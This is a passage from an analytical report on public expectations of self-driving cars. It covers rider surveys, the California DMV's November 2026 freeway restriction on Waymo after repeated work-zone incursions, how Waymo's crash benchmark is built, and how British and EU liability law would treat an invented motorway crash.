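A spokesman for AAA Idaho suggested in 2025 that people might soon lose some of their fear once they had tried the cars themselves. The 2026 surveys seem to support this. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, against 5 per cent of the rest. The Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which questioned 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, also counted those who were "somewhat comfortable". *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala's report on that survey, found that about 72 per cent of past riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of others.

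But people who already like the idea are more likely to try a ride. Among 1,000 adults who match this survey, about 70 have ridden, and 50 of those are comfortable. Of the 930 who have not, about 197 are comfortable. These figures fit two extreme explanations equally well. If riding changed nobody's mind, 247 people were comfortable from the start, and 50 of them took a ride, along with 20 of the 753 who were not comfortable. If riders instead began with the same views as everyone else, only about 15 of the 70 were comfortable beforehand, and riding won over another 35.

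People who have ridden in a driverless car differ from those who haven't in ways the ride did not cause. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 per cent of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in one, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Men and people with more education or income were also more likely to have ridden, and these groups tend to be more comfortable with the cars whether or not they have ridden in one.

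The flat national figures also don't show whether riding in a driverless car makes people more comfortable with them. If riding caused the whole 51-point gap, but only 7 per cent of adults had done it, comfort across the country would have risen by less than four points, and one year of bad news could hide a rise that small.

Cyclists and pedestrians meet these cars without booking a ride, so their views should depend less on prior enthusiasm. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) surveyed both groups in Pittsburgh, where companies have tested the cars since 2016. In every age group, those who had cycled near an autonomous vehicle rated the cars as safer than those who had not. Choice may still explain part of the difference, since nervous cyclists can avoid the streets where companies test. Comparing cities can also reduce the effect of self-selection. Kothari's *Americans Are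 Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that people are more accepting of the cars in cities where Waymo operates, although the company may have picked cities that were friendlier to begin with.

Seeing driverless cars every day does not convince everyone that they are safe. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5 per cent had used an autonomous ride-hailing service in the period the survey asked about (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

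The best test would be to question the same people before and after their first driverless ride, preferably with a lottery to decide who got one. The available studies don't do this. A Pittsburgh cycling charity surveyed local opinion in 2017 and again in 2019, but with 321 people the first time and 796 the second, so differences between the two years may come from who answered. *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* uses only the 2019 answers. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) summarises a field test of autonomous taxis in South Korea, in which people who had a good experience trusted the service more and were more inclined to use it. Riding therefore plausibly raises comfort, but it is unclear by how much, and a bad ride might lower it.

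### Other countries

Distrust of driverless cars extends beyond the United States. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 65 per cent of people worldwide said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver, and 27 per cent said they would (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Globally, nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe*). Even in Denmark, the most confident country, fewer than half said they would feel safe. People who were very worried about road crashes were less likely to say they would feel safe (24 per cent) than those who were not worried (30 per cent). In 2026, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy.

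People in mainland China seem more willing to accept driverless taxis than Americans or Britons. An undated survey reported by London Loves Business found that 55 per cent of people there were comfortable with them, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 23 per cent in Britain. Only 15 per cent were comfortable in Hong Kong, so the culture it shares with the mainland cannot explain the whole difference.

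Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about Level 3 cars, which need a driver ready to take over. People were most likely to want such a car if they expected it to be useful and enjoyable and thought that people important to them would approve. Experience with driver-assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control, was a weak predictor, but it is a poor proxy for experience of riding in a car with nobody at the wheel. Saravanos pooled all the countries, so the analysis doesn't show where acceptance is highest.

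In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis charged about a third of the normal taxi fare, and 60 per cent of the 336 people in Cai and Wang's survey there had used one. When respondents ranked ways of making ten realistic trips, the two strongest predictors of choosing the robotaxi were sensitivity to cost and a stated intention to use it. Low fares probably attract some passengers who have no particular faith in the technology. That would make riders in Wuhan less self-selected than American ones, but the sample was young and the researchers recruited many respondents at robotaxi pick-up points.

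Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 Chinese riders aged 19 to 29 for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. Some had taken only one ride, and one had taken more than 100. Even after riding in robotaxis, they were sharply divided about safety. Some thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they were cautious and obeyed the law, while others were anxious about having less control. Riders still wanted the car to explain what it was doing and wanted help in an emergency. Participants in Nilsson's workshops had wanted much the same from an automated house they had seen only on slides.

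### Comfort and control

Some expectations do not seem to depend on experience. The clearest evidence is the same American survey that found the large gap in comfort. Three in four adults wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and the same share thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. Batur and Pendyala found these views just as common among people who had ridden in a driverless car as among those who had not. On other questions, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and to say they would be more willing to cross the road in front of a self-driving car than in front of a human driver.

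Self-selection makes this result more convincing. If the wish for control came only from fear or unfamiliarity, it should be weaker among people who were keen enough to book a ride and had arrived safely. The wish was already common in 2016. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a forensic science paper that draws a comparison with cars, cites a survey of 618 Americans from that year in which 94.5 per cent wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, in a completely self-driving car. The lower figure of three in four does not necessarily mean that demand has weakened, because the two surveys used different questions and samples.

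Comfort and trust depend largely on predictive expectations, so it makes sense that they could rise after a good ride and fall after a widely reported crash. Control and oversight are normative expectations. A passenger can predict that the car will drive well and still demand a way to stop it, just as she can trust her bank and still want someone to audit it. The research after Tempe showed that people who supervise automation often step in too late, so manual control might not make her safer. That affects how to meet her demand, perhaps with a stop button or a remote operator, but it gives her no reason to stop wanting some say over the car.

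It is unclear whether the demand for very high safety would weaken as people got used to driverless cars. It persisted after Shariff tried to correct people's opinions of their own driving, but that intervention took only a few minutes, and the participants had probably never been in a driverless car. Asking regular robotaxi passengers the same question could show whether they would accept a safety level below the 79th percentile. Approval of the technology does not seem to remove the demand. In June, Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies that run them.

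## Waymo's removal from California freeways in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody was injured in the incidents that led to the order. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The order could be justified even if Waymo's figures are accurate, because the two concern different roads and different kinds of failure.

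### A year of freeway rides

On 12 November 2025, Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer driverless freeway rides, starting in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo later added Miami and Austin.

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on Bay Area freeways. Within days, the company stopped freeway rides and said its software needed to handle such zones better. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in four southern cities, partly because cars had driven into floodwater, as SFist (2026) reported. In June, Waymo filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands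 of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

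The DMV restricted Waymo's permits five days later, and the order became public on 17 November. The order covered the permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state. It continued its service on surface streets and its freeway testing with specialists at the wheel.

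On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles and that the second followed cases in which cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Like the imagined taxi at the school crossing, these cars did not reliably defer to an official. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the recalls standard steps and was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

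### The regulator's case and Waymo's

In a statement included in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman explained the decision by citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, where there are workers, vehicles and equipment. He also said the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by similar ones in May. The repeated incursions were the main reason for the decision, though the traffic break contributed to it.

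Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, which is true and relevant. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept after more than a dozen incursions in the June filing and three cars in a single closure in November. When a human driver misreads a closure, the driver behind may well read it correctly. But Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a layout that confuses one of them is likely to confuse others.

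Waymo's better argument is its crash record. If its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, an order that moves passengers into human-driven cars could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that modelled two options: releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, or waiting years for much safer ones. In the model, early release prevented more harm. Whether this finding applies to the freeway order depends on what Waymo's record measures.

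### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table shows how many Waymo vehicles were in each kind of crash per million miles, whoever was at fault, and how many would be expected with human drivers.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
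| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Over the whole distance, the benchmark predicts about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. It predicts about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death, and Waymo had three.

Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road their comparison covers, and they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but its rate would look twice as high if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

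Next they adjust for crashes that people never report to the police, which US safety officials estimate are 32 per cent of injury crashes. Waymo must report to the federal regulator every crash with an alleged injury, so its count is more complete. The researchers make this adjustment only for the first row of the table. Without it, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

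Finally, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would misrepresent both cities.

The comparison has limits, some of which Waymo acknowledges. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for estimating how the cars change the number of injuries on today's roads, but Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller. The company does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. It publishes the crash data, and journals have reviewed the method, so outsiders can check the result.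 These limits alone are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 82 per cent.

### Freeways and near misses

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a meaningful comparison. It plans to report the two kinds of road separately once it has enough freeway miles.

The surface-street figure is a poor guide to freeways because much of the improvement comes from situations that rarely arise there. Waymo had 15 injury crashes in vehicle collisions at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. Intersection collisions and crashes with pedestrians and cyclists account for about 530 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Freeways have no cross traffic and few people on foot, apart from road workers and stranded motorists. Waymo's advantage is smaller in rear-end collisions, which can happen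 on any road, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. Its cars may still be much safer than human drivers on freeways, but these figures cannot show it.

Waymo's cars could have a good freeway crash rate and still have the fault that worried the DMV, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes. If one incursion in 500 ended with a car striking a worker, fifteen incursions would carry about a 3 per cent chance of any such crash, so the record would probably look the same with or without them. If the fleet grew tenfold and the fault remained, 150 incursions would carry a 26 per cent chance. A regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after someone had been hurt.

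The crash record supports the predictive expectation that a Waymo car will probably not injure anyone on a given trip. People also have a normative expectation that every driver should stay out of closed lanes, however good the driver's record. Road workers have a particular claim to expect this because they rely on the closure for protection and did not choose to share the lane with a driverless car.

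But such rules exist to prevent harm, so the frequency of violations also matters. Human drivers enter work zones and ignore police too. A fair comparison with Waymo would require knowing how often human drivers do this per million miles, but crash records omit most violations that end without a collision. The restriction was reasonable even without that comparison, because the DMV had evidence of a specific fault that persisted after an attempted repair, and its order applied only to the roads where the incursions had occurred. Waymo could keep preventing injuries on surface streets, where its safety evidence is strongest.

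### Changing software and a rising standard

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different doubt about the record in an interview for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). He said Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the 271 million miles were driven by a system different from today's.

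Waymo answers that its fleet has grown so quickly that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. It also tests each new version against acceptance criteria before release. This reasonably defends the average, but the average is less useful for judging a particular update, which may fix one fault or introduce another without changing it noticeably. Waymo changed its software after the May incidents. The millions of miles its cars had already driven on city streets could not show whether that change would work, and by November its cars had again entered a closed work zone.

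Reimer thinks human drivers are a reasonable starting point for judging safety, but he expects the standard to rise as the service spreads. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he said. Waymo's injury rate on surface streets is 5.6 times lower than the benchmark, slightly better than the four to five times that early surveys suggested people wanted. If "magnitudes" means at least a factor of ten, Waymo meets that standard for serious injuries but not for injuries overall.

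One reason to demand more of a larger fleet is that people hear about individual crashes rather than crash rates. At its present rate, Waymo would have about 1,800 injury crashes in 2.7 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 10,000 over the same distance, but nobody could identify the 8,000 or more people who avoided injury because Waymo was driving.

Reimer also blames the way companies present the technology. Passengers expect a car with an empty driver's seat to work perfectly, although remote staff help it through situations it cannot handle. He thinks companies would earn more trust by being open about such limits. That openness would help passengers predict more accurately what the cars will do, but it would not help the workers on Route 101, who needed the cars to stay out of their work area.

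### The permit holder in place of a driver

None of the four cars in the November incidents had a driver for an officer to cite, and any passenger had chosen only a destination. The DMV therefore acted against Waymo, which holds the permits, and did not need to establish which engineer or line of code was at fault. Waymo now has to explain what it has changed and show that the change works, while losing its freeway business. This is close to what Johnson means by accountability, and it doesn't require finding that anyone deserves blame.

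Under the regulations California approved in April 2026, contained in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer must also prove that it can pay court judgments for death, injury or property damage that its vehicles cause. It can do so through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds.

### What the police can do

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the number plate and the fact that the automated system was engaged. After a traffic stop, she leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if she marked the behaviour as dangerous. The DMV can then demand video and sensor data.

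The DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes the notice as a way for police to "cite" companies, but it carries no set penalty. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, contrasts the notice with a human driver's ticket, which brings a fine and, after enough violations, the loss of a licence. The paper also says it is unclear what the DMV would do with a notice.

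Other rules help officials move the cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also electronically declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. That should help at a fire, but less at a traffic break, because a car at 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes. During a traffic break, the car itself has to recognise what the officer is doing.

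### What the motor vehicle department can do

Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It had no milder penalty to use in August 2023, when cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video of it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver.

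The new regulations add measures between a warning and a ban. The DMV can reduce a company's fleet, limit the hours, areas, types of road and weather in which its cars can drive, or require a person in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a restriction, but can impose one at once if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did with Waymo. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction remains in force meanwhile. The DMV must lift it once the company satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem. For Waymo, that means showing that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has set no date for lifting the restriction.

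The regulations allow the DMV to immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall that concerns their automated driving system. Waymo's November recalls cover its entire fleet, so the DMV could apparently have gone further and taken all of the company's cars off California's roads, including the surface streets where their record is best.

Restricting a company's permit works well when the fault is in software its cars share, because the restriction applies to every car that might repeat the mistake. It works less well for minor violations, because a company whose cars often make illegal turns may receive many notices and pay nothing until the DMV decides that the pattern is serious enough to justify limiting its permit.

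## Two laws built on expected safety, in Britain and the European Union

California's regulator restricted Waymo only after its cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes. Britain and the European Union have each passed a law that sets out in advance how safe people may expect a machine to be. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* aims to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a company responsible for each car. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products of every kind and makes the manufacturer pay for harm if a product lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

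### The careful and competent driver

Under the British Act, the transport secretary may authorise a car for self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally in particular places and conditions without anyone watching the road. The transport secretary must judge safety with the help of a Statement of Safety Principles, for which Parliament set two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make the roads safer. The lawyer Brian Wong explained in Van Fleet World's *Self-driving vehicles to be on British roads by 2026* that Parliament added the reference to careful and competent drivers during the Bill's passage. The road safety body PACTS (2024) called this standard a high bar.

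This standard is higher than average driving because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose sober, attentive drivers cover 90 per cent of the miles in a town and have two crashes per million miles, while everyone else has 12. The average is three. A careful driver who switched to a car that was only as safe as the average would become 50 per cent more likely to crash, and if only careful drivers switched, the town's roads would become more dangerous. A car with two crashes per million miles would be as safe as the careful drivers and safer than everyone else.

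Waymo compares its American cars with all human drivers, so its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes does not directly measure whether they meet the British standard. Under the draft principles, comparisons should use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules. The reduction is large enough that Waymo's cars might well meet that standard. In the invented town, careful drivers crash only a third less often than average. But the real gap between careful and average drivers may be larger, and British roads are not like those in Phoenix.

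### Arguments for a different bar

The Law Commissions, official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had considered requiring a car to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, everyone who replied to the Commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

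The government asked again in 2025, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Some respondents thought the standard too low because it seemed to accept the current number of deaths, and because machines can detect more than people and do not get distracted. They also expected the public to hold machines to a higher standard. Suggested alternatives included making the cars ten times as safe as human drivers, or adopting Vision Zero, the goal of eliminating road deaths. One proposed measure was reacting to hazards in less than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person.

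Others defended the standard as a reasonable balance, since a stricter one could delay cars that would prevent injuries. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. A higher standard would also differ from a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same careful and competent driver standard. Another concern was that very cautious cars might provoke other drivers into driving aggressively.

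There is good evidence for the prediction about public opinion. In the surveys by Liu and by Shariff, people demanded more of self-driving cars than of human drivers, and the consultation cites a report by DG Cities, a research consultancy, which found that a higher standard could considerably increase support for the cars. But some of the opposition may come from the wording, because "careful and competent" apparently sounds like a description of an ordinary motorist. The government commissioned six public workshops from DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research (named by the insurance brokers' association, BIBA, 2026). Participants moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

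The government's draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. It contains no numerical target, because the first British fleets will be too small to prove they have met one, and because crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car. Instead, it has ten principles, mostly about behaviour. For example, a car should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Waymo's November incidents would count against it under both of these principles, however good its crash record.

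Someone must still decide how good the described behaviour has to be. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an unusually concrete standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026. The government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the transport secretary can authorise any car. As of June 2026, the rules on authorisation, immunity and crash inspectors were not in force, although a permit scheme for automated taxis and buses had begun in May.

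### One crash under the British Act

An invented crash shows how the Act would work once it is in force. In 2028, Priya is reading in the driver's seat of her car, which is driving itself along a motorway near Leeds. The car fails to recognise that a row of cones has closed its lane. It then sounds an alarm that gives Priya ten seconds to take over, but six seconds later it hits Tom, a road worker, and breaks his leg.

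Under the Act, Priya is a user-in-charge, a person who is in a position to drive while the car drives itself. She cannot be guilty of careless driving, or any other offence, because of the way the car drives. She must still be sober and hold a licence, and she may not use a car in an obviously dangerous state. The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or George McGee in Key Largo, because it covers only authorised cars that do not need anyone to watch the road.

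The timing matters because of the alarm, which the Act calls a transition demand. The company responsible for the car's driving is its authorised self-driving entity. The table shows what the two parties' legal positions would be if the crash happened differently.

| What happens | Priya | The self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits Tom within the ten seconds | Immune | Faces penalties |
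| Priya takes the wheel after four seconds but cannot avoid Tom | Immune if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances | Faces penalties for entering the closed lane |
| The ten seconds run out and the car drives on into Tom, although its authorisation required it to stop safely | Immune | Faces penalties |
| The ten seconds run out, the car stops in its lane as its authorisation allows, and a van hits it | Loses her immunity | Faces penalties only if stopping there broke a traffic law or a condition of its authorisation |

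In the last case, the law treats Priya as a driver who let her car stop on a motorway and did nothing, though prosecutors would still have to prove an offence. In the second case, Priya is in much the same position as Porter's Jacinta, but the Act would not punish her for delegating the driving, even if she had no good reason to.

Priya's weak point is the evidence. To rely on her immunity in court, she has to prove that the car was driving itself and that the ten seconds had not run out. She could prove both from the car's records, but she may need the company to produce them.

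The self-driving entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it has general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself. The car near Leeds committed a "traffic infraction", meaning it did something that would have been an offence if a person had been driving. The UK Parliament did not require anything to be known about this imaginary person's state of mind, so it does not matter that a machine cannot be careless in the way a human can.

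The transport secretary can then fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend the authorisation of every car of that type. The company may also have to compensate road users for "inconvenience or annoyance", which could include the drivers stuck behind the crash. Californian police can only report a driverless car's violation to the DMV, but the British government will be able to fine a company for a single infraction. Regulations still have to set the maximum fine, which may depend on the company's turnover. These are civil penalties, so nobody would be convicted of the car's careless driving.

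Under a separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates Tom and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

If Priya had been in a driverless taxi, she would have had no driving duties. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for noticing and dealing with problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns as examples. Suppose the taxi stops safely before the cones and asks for help, but the operator ignores the request for an hour, leaving the taxi obstructing the road. If the operator's failure alone caused the infraction, the self-driving entity does not face the penalties for it.

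### Finding causes without assigning blame

The Act also creates government inspectors to investigate crashes so that the risks can be understood and reduced. The inspectors may not try to establish blame or liability. They can require a company to hand over data, can search its premises with a warrant, and can interview a witness before the police do. Their report may contain findings that let a reader infer who was to blame, but it may not give an opinion about blame.

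This would help stop people from treating early verdicts, like the Tempe police chief's, as explanations. Engineers may also speak more freely to inspectors who aren't trying to assign blame. That depends partly on whether lawyers can later use the inspectors' report in court, which the Act leaves to future regulations.

### Limits on what sellers may suggest

McGee's case, together with the name "Autopilot", shows why the Act regulates marketing as well as driving. The transport secretary may reserve certain words and symbols for authorised cars, and using them to market other cars is an offence. So is any business communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. Either offence carries up to two years in prison, and a director who agreed to it or allowed it through neglect is also guilty.

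A seller has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to prevent the confusion. As of June 2026, the offence of confusing drivers was not yet in force, and the power to reserve words was in force only for limited purposes. The words the government chooses to reserve will partly determine whether a carmaker can still use a name like Autopilot. The rules are meant to keep drivers' predictive expectations accurate, while the safety principles set a normative expectation.

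### What a person is entitled to expect

The EU directive applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must have it in their national law by 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers products sold earlier. Liability is strict, so a victim only has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The new directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

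The directive lets victims claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. Victims cannot claim for financial loss alone, so the executive stranded by Matthias's lifts could not claim for his missed meeting, and Jake Moffatt could not have claimed for his air fare. The directive also does not cover discrimination, which is the subject of Colorado's rule.

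A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the maker designed, labelled and presented the product;
- how people could reasonably be expected to use it;
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale;
- the foreseeable effect of other products used with it;
- when the maker sold it or, if later, gave up control of it;
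- safety rules, including those on cybersecurity;
- recalls and other safety measures by the authorities or the companies involved;
- the needs of the people it is meant for;
- if its purpose is to prevent harm, any failure to do so.

The directive's recitals are introductory notes that guide courts in interpreting it. On learning, the recitals in the text published by the Council of the EU state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such behaviour. The directive does not settle whether the manufacturer deserves blame, but under it unpredictability is a poor reason for refusing compensation.

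"Entitled to expect" is a normative standard, and the courts decide what it requires. They have to consider what the public at large may rightly demand, which can differ from what people actually expect. For example, a court could find a car safe enough even if its death rate were higher than the very low rates that people in Liu's surveys would accept.

Actual expectations can also be lower than the legal standard. Suppose the manual warns that the car may fail to detect road workers, and every owner reads and believes this. The owners predict the fault, but Tom never agreed to it and is still entitled to expect the car to avoid him. The recitals confirm that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

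However, a manufacturer cannot look up the required level of safety, and judges in different countries may disagree about it. To make rulings more consistent, member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database. Some American states use a similar consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many others ask whether the maker could have used a safer design.

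### The same crash in the European Union

If Priya's car hits Tom near Lyon instead of Leeds, he can claim against its manufacturer under the French law that implements the directive. He has to prove that the car was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. This would be difficult without the car's records, so the directive helps him in several ways.

Once Tom has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction, and driving through a row of cones into a worker might also qualify.

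If the evidence is still too technical for Tom to prove his case, perhaps because the fault lies in a neural network, he needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury. He does not have to explain how the network works. The manufacturer may challenge any of these presumptions.

The manufacturer could argue that Priya should have taken over. Even if she was partly at fault, it would still owe Tom full compensation, though national law might let it recover some of the money from her. Tom's own carelessness could reduce his award. If another company supplied the defective software, the two companies would be jointly and severally liable to him. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, so Tom would still have someone to sue in the EU.

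The manufacturer might instead argue that the car was safe when sold and that a later update introduced the fault. This defence normally works for a product that becomes defective after sale, but not when the cause is software that remains under the manufacturer's control. Official approval of the car would not be enough either, because the manufacturer would have to show that the law had required the feature that made the car defective.

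The manufacturer's best remaining defence would be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the car was under its control. What the company knew is irrelevant. Makers of learning machines may often rely on this defence, arguing that no test would have revealed what the machine later learned. Tom's lawyer could answer that the defect was the lack of limits on what the car could learn, which engineers could have discovered before the company sold it. The defence looks weak for this crash in any case, because after Waymo's recalls in 2026, a manufacturer could hardly claim in 2028 that nobody knew roadworks could confuse a self-driving car.

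Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. Tom could therefore win in one country and lose in another on the same facts.

### When expectations rise

People may expect more of self-driving cars in 2033 than they do now. Suppose Priya bought her car in March 2027 and it hits Tom in 2033 instead. Under the 1985 directive, a court would judge the car by what people were entitled to expect when the manufacturer first put it on the market. The new directive moves that date if the manufacturer keeps control of the car, and the ability to update its software counts as control. If the manufacturer can still update Priya's car in 2033, the court should presumably judge it by the expectations of 2033.

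The manufacturer cannot keep the older standard by choosing not to send updates, because control depends on whether it can send them. It also cannot escape liability for a defect by failing to supply an update needed for safety. But if it supplies the update and Priya does not install it, it may have a defence.

Rising standards can count against an older car, but a court cannot call it defective only because a better model or a newer version of its software exists. If new cars stop in half the distance, that alone does not make Priya's car defective. A court would need a further reason to think people were entitled to expect more from hers, such as a recall or a new safety rule.

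Updates can also extend the time victims have to claim. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, so claims over Priya's car would end in March 2037 unless a victim had already started proceedings. An ordinary update does not change this, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Under the recitals, such a modification can result from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety law has no definition of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a danger, increases one or changes the nature of one.

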